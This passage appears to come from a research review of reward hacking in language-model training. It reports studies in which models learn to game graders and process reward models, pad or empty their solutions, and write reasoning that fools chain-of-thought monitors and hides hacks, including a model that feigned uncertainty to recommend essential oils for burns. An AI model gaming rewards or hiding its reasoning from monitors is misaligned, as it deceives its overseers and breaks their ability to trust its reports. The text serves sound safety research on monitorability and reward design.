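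The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on short Python problems. The model saw two tests for each problem and earned reward for passing them, while a third test stayed hidden and served as the ground truth. Another copy of the model acted as a monitor, reading the reasoning and judging whether the model being trained was hacking. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on some examples of hacking, so that it would try both honest and dishonest solutions. When the reward included the monitor's judgment, the model hacked less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it learned to write reasoning that the monitor accepted, and went back to hacking.

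Anwar and colleagues also found that models can learn to hide reward hacking without the penalty, which agrees with the sign flip in the loan task and with Yan and Hewitt's results. In a mathematics task, the checker accepted any negative number as well as the right answer, and the system prompt hinted at this. In another task, the model had to translate a mathematical statement into the formal language Lean, but earned reward for anything that compiled, including a theorem that just states "True". Even with no monitor in the reward, the models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the flaw, and the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply. Adding the monitor to the reward slowed the growth of hacking but made the hiding worse.

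### Penalising only the output

One response to Baker's result is to penalise only the model's final output. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) found in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that this can still change the reasoning. They identify two mechanisms, which are easiest to see in the training update.

Let $x$ be the task, $z$ the reasoning and $o$ the output. Let $R$ be the task reward, and let $P$ be a penalty that depends only on the output. In outline, ordinary training moves the model's parameters in the direction

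$$(R+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) \;+\; (R+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(o\mid x,z).$$

The term on the left makes the reasoning more or less likely, and it contains $P$ even though the penalty does not depend directly on the reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking output, so training reinforces that reasoning. Drori and colleagues call this *conditional* spillover. It is the same backward credit as in the incentive argument, except that here it carries a penalty from the output to the reasoning.

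The term on the right trains the model to write outputs that avoid the penalty. Because the same parameters produce the reasoning, this training may change the reasoning in the same way. The researchers call this *parametric* spillover.

Each mechanism has its own remedy. *Reward targeting* removes $P$ from the term on the left, so the penalty no longer reinforces or discourages any particular reasoning. *Mind and face*, an idea from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, uses two models with no shared parameters, one to write the reasoning and the other to write the output.

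Reward targeting resembles myopic optimisation, but only in how it handles the penalty. The reasoning still gets credit for the task reward, and therefore for any hack that raises it. The method aims only to keep the hack visible, not to remove the incentive to hack.

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies in three settings and averaged ten runs for each result:

- **Reading the answer from a file.** Qwen3-8B had to submit the answer to a puzzle through a Python script. The correct answer was random, so the only reliable way to find it was to read the script that checked it. The researchers penalised outputs that mentioned this. The model went on submitting correct answers, but its reasoning mentioned reading the script less often. The two remedies together removed the effect and kept the reward high.
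- **Factoring a derivative.** A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, with a penalty for writing out the expanded derivative in the output. The expanded form disappeared from the reasoning as well. The combined remedies brought most of it back at the same reward.
- **Using a hint.** Qwen3-4B answered questions with a hint attached, such as a claim that a professor had given the answer. The correct answer was random, and only the hint revealed it. Under a penalty for mentioning the hint, the model still used it but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Together, the remedies kept the reasoning about as open as without a penalty, but the reward fell to nearly zero. Each one alone also lowered the reward.

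The remedies helped in two of the three settings, but one of those, the derivative task, does not really show hidden reasoning. A reader pointed out that the model may simply have stopped using the expanded form, and the researchers agreed that the task shows a large change in reasoning, not obfuscation. That leaves one clear success against hidden reasoning and one damaging failure.

In the file and hint tasks, the model also couldn't reliably earn the reward without the behaviour it was penalised for mentioning. The penalty could therefore stop the model from mentioning the behaviour, but could stop the behaviour itself only if the model gave up the task. A model with a workable honest way to earn the reward might respond differently, as Baker's agent partly did.

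### Does hiding carry over to new tasks?

In May 2026, Mitrani, sassanb and colleagues reported in *Learned Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Generalises to Unseen Tasks* that an agent that learns to hide the hacks it was penalised for can also hide hacks on unseen tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that its reasoning is trustworthy where it was never penalised.

The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with extra information that the system prompt told the model not to use. In one set, the prompt included the scores that a grader would give to each answer, and in another, the user stated a mistaken belief. The reward favoured answers that used this information. The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on three of the sets, then tested them on the fourth and on medical questions in which the user holds a dangerous false belief. In some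 runs they penalised reasoning that revealed the hack, and in others they penalised only a summary written after the reasoning.

Both penalties could produce models that hacked on unfamiliar tasks while the monitor flagged hardly any of their reasoning. When asked about treating burns, a model trained with the summary penalty pretended to be unsure about basic first aid, then chose the user's preferred treatment, essential oils. It had seen no medical questions in this training. Other models filled their reasoning with largely irrelevant remarks, or wrote normal-looking reasoning that always arrived at the hacked answer.

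The evidence is weaker than these examples suggest. The published graphs show the clearest cases out of four runs. The training questions also marked the extra information with special tags, so the models might have learned a rule about the tags. When the researchers removed the tags, the hiding still carried over for the 8-billion-parameter model in two of the four held-out sets, but less strongly. It didn't carry over in the set about users' beliefs. The models needed no reasoning to pick the favoured answer, which makes hiding easy. The results show that the habit can generalise in small models, but give little idea of how often that would happen in a normal training run.

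Models can also hide their reasoning inside the text. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) found that penalties can lead a model to encode its reasoning and to apply the encoding to cases that were not in its training.

### Can developers get the evidence back?

*When Monitors Fail* also used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect hacking. The probes still detected most of it after the policies had learned to fool the text monitor and their reasoning no longer revealed the hacking.

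But a probe may stop working too if developers put it in the reward. Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where it could overwrite the tests. They found that models could evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in both probes and language-model judges. Monitors that gave the policy more information to learn from suppressed hacking more, but policies also evaded them more often. This trade-off is awkward because a penalty can't change the policy's behaviour without giving it some information to learn from.

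Adding easier problems to the training did reduce hacking, as the incentive argument would predict, since honest attempts then succeed more often. In two other environments, where models could flatter users or make up biographical facts, some improved monitors brought hacking down to its level before training.

Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding informative reasoning directly. Their added reward measures how much more likely an output is after its own reasoning than after the other reasoning samples for the same task. Leaving out an adjustment for length, it is

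$$\log \pi(o_i\mid x,z_i) \;-\; \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big),$$

where $K$ is the number of samples. Suppose there are two samples, and a program that merely hard-codes the tests has a probability of 0.5 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.3, so the reward is $\log(0.5/0.3)$, or about 0.51. If both samples are equally bland and the program has a probability of 0.3 after either, the reward is zero. Bland reasoning therefore costs the agent something, and nobody has to specify which hacks to look for.

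When this reward was added to the task and monitor rewards, the model stopped hacking in the Python task and never started in the mathematics task. In the Lean task it hacked less but didn't stop. A policy might game this measure too, for example by repeating its answer in the reasoning. When the researchers told a larger model that the evaluator favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, it repeated the answer at least twice in 55% of its reasoning samples, compared with 4% under a standard prompt. They judged that only about 1% of samples deliberately exploited the grading.

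A follow-up by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied a similar reward to a model that had already learned to hide its hacking. Before this extra training, the model hacked in 86.3% of its attempts at the Python task, and the monitor's recall, the share of hacks it caught, was 1.4%. Afterwards, the model hacked in 26.6% of attempts and recall was 37.4%. By these averages, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model replacing hacks with honest solutions, and the monitor still missed more than half of the remaining hacks. When the model was instead trained only to write reasoning of about the same length, it hacked in 64.4% of attempts and recall was 3.9%.

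Weak pressure on the reasoning may do little damage. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure would make models less monitorable.

### Rewards for correct steps

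These experiments show that a lack of warnings from a monitor is much weaker evidence of good behaviour once developers have trained the model to avoid triggering them. None of the experiments combined rewards for correct steps with a flawed outcome measure, so they don't show that such rewards have the same effect.

Much probably depends on whether the agent can describe its hack honestly and still score well. The agent that writes easy tests can, so it would gain nothing by obscuring its reasoning. The hack would then remain even though the reasoning stayed readable.

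Correctness rewards can make reasoning less informative in another way. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small models with a reward for each sentence that was faithful to a given text. The models began to write correct sentences that added nothing to the reasoning. Such sentences give a monitor little information, though they don't conceal a hack.

In other tasks, rewards for correct steps might make the reasoning more useful to a monitor. If a model needs a sound derivation to reach the right answer, the step scores and the outcome reward both favour writing one. This requires the scorer to distinguish a sound derivation from text that only resembles one, even after the policy has trained against the scorer.

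## Tests of how easily process reward models are fooled

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested whether PRMs can distinguish sound reasoning from text that only resembles it. They edited finished solutions, searched for text that raises a PRM's score, and trained a policy on that score alone. They used two openly available PRM families, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRMs estimate at each step how likely the solution is to succeed, so the researchers used the last step's score as the solution's score. The Qwen PRM is designed to find the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score.

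### Edits to finished solutions

The solutions came from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people marked the first wrong step of each flawed solution. GPT-4o edited them in eight ways. Four edits changed only the style, for example rephrasing a step or adding words. The other four corrupted the reasoning or its link to the question. One of these replaced the question, so that a solution about how far Jeff walks to work followed a question about the length of a rope. The table shows the average change in score for five of the eight edits.

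| Edit | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits barely moved the scores, but some corrupted solutions kept high ones. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the two PRMs miss different kinds of corruption. They say the Skywork PRM reliably penalises an unrelated question, which the Qwen PRM mostly doesn't, while the Qwen PRM catches many inserted assumptions that the Skywork PRM hardly penalises. Their averages support the claim about assumptions but not the one about unrelated questions, which lowered the average score more under the Qwen PRM. The safer conclusion is that each PRM misses some kinds of corruption.

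Other harmless edits do change scores. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions. Adding steps that only restated earlier ones raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases. The Skywork PRM was more sensitive to step order. Putting the steps in a different but still valid order raised its score by more than 10% in 30.2% of cases. Inserting words such as "clearly" had less effect on both PRMs.

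### Searching for text that raises the score

For the next test, Tiwari and colleagues took eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students. They used the PRM's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the score, to find a string of up to 100 tokens that raised the average score. They then added the same string to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 exam.

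| PRM | Score without the string | With 50 tokens | With 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.320 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.287 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

The strings that raised the smaller Skywork PRM's scores were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". They added no mathematics, yet they tripled the score on problems not used in the search.

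The larger Skywork PRM resisted the attack much better, and the attack on the Qwen PRM failed. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the use of the lowest step score, which a high score on another step can't raise. But even on the solutions the search was optimising, the score fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 tokens, so the failed attack is weak evidence that no effective string exists. Ordinary training, without access to the PRM's gradients, soon produced a much simpler way to get the maximum score from the same PRM.

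### Training on the score alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 AIME problems, using a PRM's score as the only reward. They also tracked the share of correct answers.

With Skywork-1.5B as the PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4%, or about one of the exam's 30 problems a year. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

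The two PRMs failed in different ways. The policy fooled the Skywork PRM into giving high scores to elaborate but flawed solutions. The Qwen PRM passed the only step, an opening sentence that arguably contains no mistake, but the answer as a whole was worthless.

To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The untrained policy scored 0.246 on these problems and the trained policy 0.641, a gain of 0.395. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472, so they had lost 0.169. The share of the gain that depended on style is therefore

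$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it may not reflect better reasoning. It could equally come from incorrect mathematical content that the PRM rewards, which would fit the low accuracy during training.

In the earlier edits, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the score by only 0.02 on average, whereas rephrasing the trained policy's solutions lowered it by 0.169. The PRMs differed in size, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a PRM's scores can seem insensitive to style until a policy has trained against it and found the style it scores highly. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems and formats of reasoning, and a policy in training can soon write text unlike anything in the PRM's training data.

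### How far the training result carries

The set-up made hacking likely. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost no AIME problems, so training had hardly any correct solutions to reinforce, and hacks spread most easily when correct solutions are rare. The problems were also hard for the PRM. *VeriGate* found that the Qwen PRM's scores match correctness reasonably well on the MATH-500 benchmark but much less well on harder problem sets. There was also no outcome reward, under which the empty sentence would have earned nothing. The runs show that a model can learn to exploit a PRM's weaknesses during training without anyone planning an attack, but they don't directly test combined step-level and outcome rewards.

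This kind of collapse can also happen with larger policies and easier problems. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, policies of up to 7 billion parameters trained on problems from the easier MATH dataset, with three runs per setting. When the only reward was the score from a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B began to write empty or nearly empty replies within 50 iterations. The PRM scored such replies at about 0.65.

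The same researchers trained a second PRM on the same solutions, replacing the human labels with a language model's estimates of where the first error was. The two policies specialised in mathematics showed no sign of hacking this PRM. A general-purpose policy, Qwen2.5-7B, did hack it by writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For one problem about a parabola, it wrote only that it would start from the two given points, and scored 0.98.

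To find the cause of this difference, they trained a third PRM in the ordinary way but on labels produced by the second. The policy stopped giving empty replies and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The form of the hack therefore seems to depend mainly on the pattern of labels the PRM learned from.

### What a developer would see without the answers

Tiwari and colleagues could recognise these hacks because they knew the correct answers. Without those answers, a developer would have seen the Skywork score climb from 0.1 to above 0.8, just as it might if the model had learned to solve the problems. Anyone who read a few replies would have noticed the Qwen collapse. The Skywork solutions would have been harder to judge, because finding the mistake would mean closely following a long competition argument, which is the work developers use PRMs to avoid.

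*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in a task where a program can grade explanations exactly. A model explains why an access-control rule allowed or blocked an action, citing features such as the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out every minimal set of features that settles the decision.

A model with 4 billion parameters learned to cite too many features when trained on a flawed grader, which checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. In one late example, it cited eight features where three would do. The flawed grader's score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact grader instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average.

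The padded explanations didn't become unusually long, so a developer monitoring length would have noticed nothing odd. Arunkumar and colleagues found some harm from this grader in all ten replication runs, and a difference of more than two standard errors in seven, but the size of the harm didn't replicate. Random grading errors weakened the training signal but didn't teach the model to pad its explanations.

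### Why lenient errors matter most

PRMs tend to accept wrong steps more often than they reject correct ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Qwen PRM accepts 69% of the wrong steps in the PRMBench benchmark but rejects only 4% of the correct ones. The paper traces this bias partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error.

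They also prove that the two kinds of error have different effects when a scorer picks one of many sampled solutions. Suppose a share $p$ of the solutions is correct, and the scorer accepts every correct solution and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. With enough samples, the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\alpha}.$$

If the scorer accepts half of the wrong solutions, a model that is right half the time reaches 67% accuracy. A model that is right 3% of the time reaches only about 6%, however many solutions it samples. A scorer that rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one only increases the number of samples needed. The proof covers selection from a fixed model, but training against the scorer can also raise $\alpha$, the share of wrong solutions it accepts.

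### Attempts to harden the scorer

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a PRM against a generator that rewrites correct steps. The generator gets a reward of 1 if the rewritten step is wrong but the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. The two models train in turns, so the generator's errors become subtler as the PRM improves. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM still catches older kinds of error.

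Juneja and colleagues report that models guided by this PRM were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest earlier PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on problems unlike the PRM's training data. The individual scores they publish for five benchmarks and four models show smaller gains, about 2.3 points on average and 3.1 on JEEBench, the benchmark behind the 5.3-point figure. A 12-billion-parameter model reached 86.8% on MATH-500 when trained with the PRM's scores as its reward, compared with 80.0% when the reward was based on final answers.

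Most of this evidence concerns the accuracy of the guided model, which can improve while the PRM remains easy to exploit. Unlike Tiwari and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues didn't report whether a policy's PRM score and accuracy drifted apart during training. Their PRM missed some errors, especially when a solution used a theorem without checking its conditions. For example, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series that doesn't alternate. It probably missed such errors because the generator rarely produced them, which gave the PRM little chance to learn them.

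Agrawal and colleagues retrained the Qwen PRM to score a correct step above a wrong one in the same context. Some of their wrong examples were later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. The retrained PRM accepted 47% of wrong steps, down from 69%, so a policy could still find many that it accepts. It also rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%. A small policy trained on the new scores improved from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K but did slightly worse on two of the five other benchmarks.

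Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, looked for edits that make a correct answer wrong but still raise its score. On GSM8K solutions, they found 44 such edits when they averaged the Qwen PRM's step scores, and one when they used the lowest step score. Padding a solution with extra steps can raise its average score but not its minimum. However, using the minimum gives a policy an incentive to write less, because every extra step is another chance of a low score. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on the Qwen PRM ended up writing a single sentence.

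They then fine-tuned the PRM on these edits and attacked it again on other problems. The share of problems with a successful attack fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%. The largest increase in score fell proportionally less, from 0.333 to about 0.2. In a simulation where they knew the severity of every weakness, repairing 96% of attack types left one that was 62% as severe as the original worst. Shihab and Afrin prove that the share of repaired types alone can't put a useful limit on how severe the worst remaining weakness is. Even a rare weakness matters, because training can make a rare hack common.

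Better detection of wrong steps also wouldn't remove the reward for the Qwen policy's empty sentence, which contains no error. The scorer would have to measure progress as well as correctness. The Skywork PRMs are meant to do this, since they estimate the chance of success, but the policy trained against one of them learned to write solutions that only seemed to make progress.

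## Training runs that compare ways of combining the two rewards

Developers of maths and coding models often have a check on the final result as well as a PRM, so they can train on both kinds of reward at once. They then need a rule for combining them. The common rules are:

- a weighted sum, the combined return $\lambda S + O$ of the incentive argument
- an average, which uses the mean step score in place of the sum $S$
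- a minimum, which counts only the lowest step score
- a gate, which counts the step scores only if the final result is correct
- a fading weight, which starts as a weighted sum and reduces $\lambda$ to zero during training

### What padding earns under each rule

In this example with invented numbers, a five-step solution reaches a wrong answer. Four of the steps score 0.9, and the fifth contains a mistake and scores 0.4. The model then pads the solution to 20 steps with 15 harmless restatements that score 0.9 each. The last column shows a correct five-step solution in which every step scores 0.9.

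| Step reward | Wrong, 5 steps | Wrong, 20 steps | Correct, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum, only if the answer is correct | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |

With the plain sum, an outcome reward of 1 for the correct answer is too small to put the correct solution ahead. At $\lambda = 1$ the padded wrong solution gets 17.5 and the correct one 5.5, and at $\lambda = 0.1$ they get 1.75 and 1.45. Padding can raise or lower the average, and restatements that scored 0.7 would have lowered it to 0.725. The minimum doesn't change as long as no restatement scores below 0.4. The gate removes the reward for padding a wrong solution, but padding the correct one to 20 steps would still raise its step reward from 4.5 to 18.

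*Stop Summation* compares the sum and the minimum in real training, with a PRM trained on PRM800K and three Qwen models as policies. In one training example, the task was to rotate a complex number. The model wrote three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely, so the policy learned to plan and never solve anything.

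Under the minimum rule, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get nothing. In the rotation example, this made all the steps less likely, especially the first wrong one. Training was stable and matched the accuracy of training on answer checks in 30% as many training steps. The PRM was still open to exploitation, and some policies shrank their solutions to one step or none. Adding 10% verifiable rewards to the step scores reduced the hacking further and produced the best model in the experiments.

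### Three exploits from one scorer

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found in *ScalePRM* that the form of the hack changed with the rule for combining the rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 17,000 problems. Their PRM had 14 billion parameters, and its best version wrote out a check of each step before giving a verdict on the whole solution. That verdict also served as the "outcome" part of their mixed rewards, so nothing in these rewards depended on the correct answer.

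When the verdict was the only reward and the answer format was unrestricted, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. The model had learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, asked how many minutes a walk takes, it gave a walking speed, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward. Checking against the correct answer, 204, would have rejected this response. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one answer with nothing after it.

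Their second exploit came from an average. If the PRM marks $k$ of $n$ steps as correct and gives the verdict $y$ (0 or 1), the reward is

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y.$$

Solutions grew steadily longer under this rule. The solution to a problem about number bases had 19 steps after 80 training steps and 39 steps after 270, with the same correct answer both times. If the PRM marks two of the 19 steps as wrong, splitting steps to add 20 correct ones raises the reward by only 0.02. But GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group of sampled solutions. When all 16 solutions in a group get the same verdict, the policy learns only from differences of this size.

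A third rule divided each step's reward by the number of steps and credited each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Before normalisation, the first step of a correct five-step solution gets 1 under this rule and the last gets 0.2. The policy soon began putting the whole solution into a single step, which gives all of it 1.

With the format requirement in place, however, the PRM's verdict was a good reward. Models trained on it averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for models rewarded for matching the correct answers. Adding step scores from the same PRM made the reward worse, and the 40/60 mix gave the lowest accuracy of the four rules tested.

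### Fading the step reward

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers, with tasks ranging from choosing shots to "Fine Cut", which covers sound and transitions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn. A program, Gemini 3.1 Pro or both scored the finished edit, depending on the task. They trained the model for 50 updates on 716 tasks and tested it on 81 tasks from other films. They either kept the weight on the per-turn score at 0.5 or reduced it to zero between updates 20 and 30.

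| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls | Runs cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Fading process weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent inspected more frames than the agent trained on outcomes alone and called about three times as many tools. In 44.1% of test runs, it used up its budget before finishing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a similar failure in web agents that keep filling in form fields and never submit the form.

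The editing agent resembles the coding agent that writes easy tests, because each extra look at the footage may well deserve a good score. But the editing agent's failure is obvious, because it never delivers the edit.

Zhao and colleagues compared each turn's process score only with scores at the same turn in other attempts, and didn't add the scores of later turns. Credit passed back from later process scores therefore can't explain the agent's behaviour. The agent learned to take the kind of turn that the judge scored highly. A myopic agent might do the same if its overseer gave too little credit for finishing.

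The process reward was useful early on, and even the fixed weight improved Fine Cut, the longest task type. Fading the weight kept that benefit and avoided most of the damage. But the researchers chose when to fade it after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, which they could recognise only from the outcome score. For Fine Cut, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone produces that score in both training and testing. An edit that it wrongly scored highly would therefore have counted as an improvement both times.

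### When one reward is easier to earn

Two papers from autumn 2026 examine a more general problem with adding rewards together. Their extra rewards are for things like brevity and format, so they don't test step scores directly. The same problem should arise with step scores wherever acceptable-looking steps are easier to produce than a correct result.

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length control equally when training a model on maths. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had switched to short, well-formatted wrong answers. Once these made up most of the sampled answers, training had few correct ones to reinforce.

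The effect of fixed weights on final accuracy depended on the model. They lowered the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three benchmarks from 55.9% to 37.5%, but raised that of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 8.5% to 15.9%. Yuan and colleagues then tried shifting weight towards whichever reward was lagging, unstable or no longer improving, which gave 60.7% for Qwen and 18.6% for DeepSeek. If they had judged the Qwen model by the mean of its three scores, they would have preferred the less accurate fixed-weight version, at 75.4 against 66.8.

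*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains why training tends to favour the easier reward. Suppose a short guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, while a careful solution is correct 37% of the time and short 10% of the time. If each success earns 1 point, the guess averages 1.1 points and the careful solution 0.47. The paper proves, for a simplified model, that GRPO's average behaviour moves towards the easier reward from every starting point under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them.

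They then trained Qwen3-4B on maths with a reward for correctness and a second reward, either for answers under 200 tokens or for negative final answers. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in four attempts.

| Rule | Brevity as second reward | Negative answers as second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.220 | 0.041 |
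| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Second reward only if correct | 0.581 | 0.632 |

The models that failed under the brevity reward wrote answers of about nine tokens. The gated model's answers averaged 175 tokens, down from 310 with correctness as the only reward, and it lost little accuracy. The minimum did badly here, even though *Stop Summation* found it stable. *Stop Summation* took the minimum over steps, while these runs took it over two different goals, so success there doesn't guarantee success here.

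Li and colleagues trace the reason a weight of only 0.1 on brevity did so much harm to GRPO's normalisation. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard problem are wrong and only one is short. The short attempt gets a reward of 0.1 and the others get 0. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.0125, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.033, so the short attempt gets an advantage of about 2.6. A reward of 1 would have given the same advantage, because the mean and standard deviation would also have been ten times larger, so the weight has no effect in a group like this. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the 0.9 and 0.1 weights failed with both second rewards.

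This also affects the incentive argument, in which a high enough $\lambda$ can make honest work the strategy with the higher total reward. That calculation leaves out normalisation, so on hard problems the policy may be trained with a different balance of the two rewards from the one the developer chose.

### Using the step scorer only when every answer fails

*What Broke &amp; Why* points out that every attempt may fail at the start of training on a hard task, so a gate on correctness would remove the step scores when the model has nothing else to learn from. The guide recommends keeping rewards for structure, safety and verified progress active throughout training, and gating only extras such as efficiency.

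*VeriGate* reverses the gate. If some of the eight sampled answers to a problem are correct and others are not, it uses only the answer check. If all eight are wrong, it uses the PRM's step scores instead. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct produced no correct answer for 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset before training, and still produced none for 39.9% after one pass through the data.

The small model scored 39.8% on MATH-500 when trained on answers alone and 14.2% when trained on the product of the PRM's scores. Adding the gate to the PRM product raised its result to 39.6%. The full method, which credits each step with its own score and all later ones, reached 41.6% with the gate and 34.0% without it. The differences were much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.7% with answers alone, 61.0% with PRM scores alone and 62.3% with the full method. The gate seems to prevent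 a lot of harm in the small model, while the PRM adds only a little beyond the answer check on this benchmark.

The researchers also tried adding the outcome reward, with a weight between 0 and 1, to every step score. Higher weights brought no consistent improvement and sometimes lowered accuracy.

The test for hacking was to score answers to hard problems with both the PRM used in training and a second PRM not used in training.

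| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the second PRM | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| *VeriGate* | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first model scored high on the PRM it trained on but not on the other PRM, which is strong evidence that it had learned the first PRM's quirks. The researchers also conclude that *VeriGate* improves reasoning. The second PRM's score supports this, but both models solved fewer than 2% of these problems.

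The method is provably unaffected by any trick that raises or rescales the PRM's rewards by the same amount for every step of every sampled answer, because it uses only relative scores. This protection is limited because a new trick first appears in one or two of the eight answers, where it creates a difference that training can reinforce. Padding could also still increase the reward on problems where the PRM determines it, because each step is credited with the sum of later scores.

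### Step rewards that predict the answer

Another way to prevent padding is to choose step rewards whose sum has a definite meaning. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, train a PRM to estimate $h_t$, the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at step $t$ if it was sound until then. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, gives each step the reward $\log(1-h_t)$, so the total for a solution is

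$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log(1-h_t) = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1-h_t),$$

the logarithm of the estimated probability that the answer is correct. No step can have a reward above zero, so padding can't raise the total. Five steps with a 0.9 chance of being sound give an estimate of 0.59, while 20 such steps give 0.12.

The formula comes from potential-based shaping without the final deduction, so the total works as a learned outcome reward that arrives in instalments.

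The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of step reward, and also combined some of them with an answer check. The table shows the average of the scores they report on six benchmarks.

| Step reward | Without answer check | With answer check |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | – |
| Minimum rule from *Stop Summation* | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 48.5% | 49.7% |

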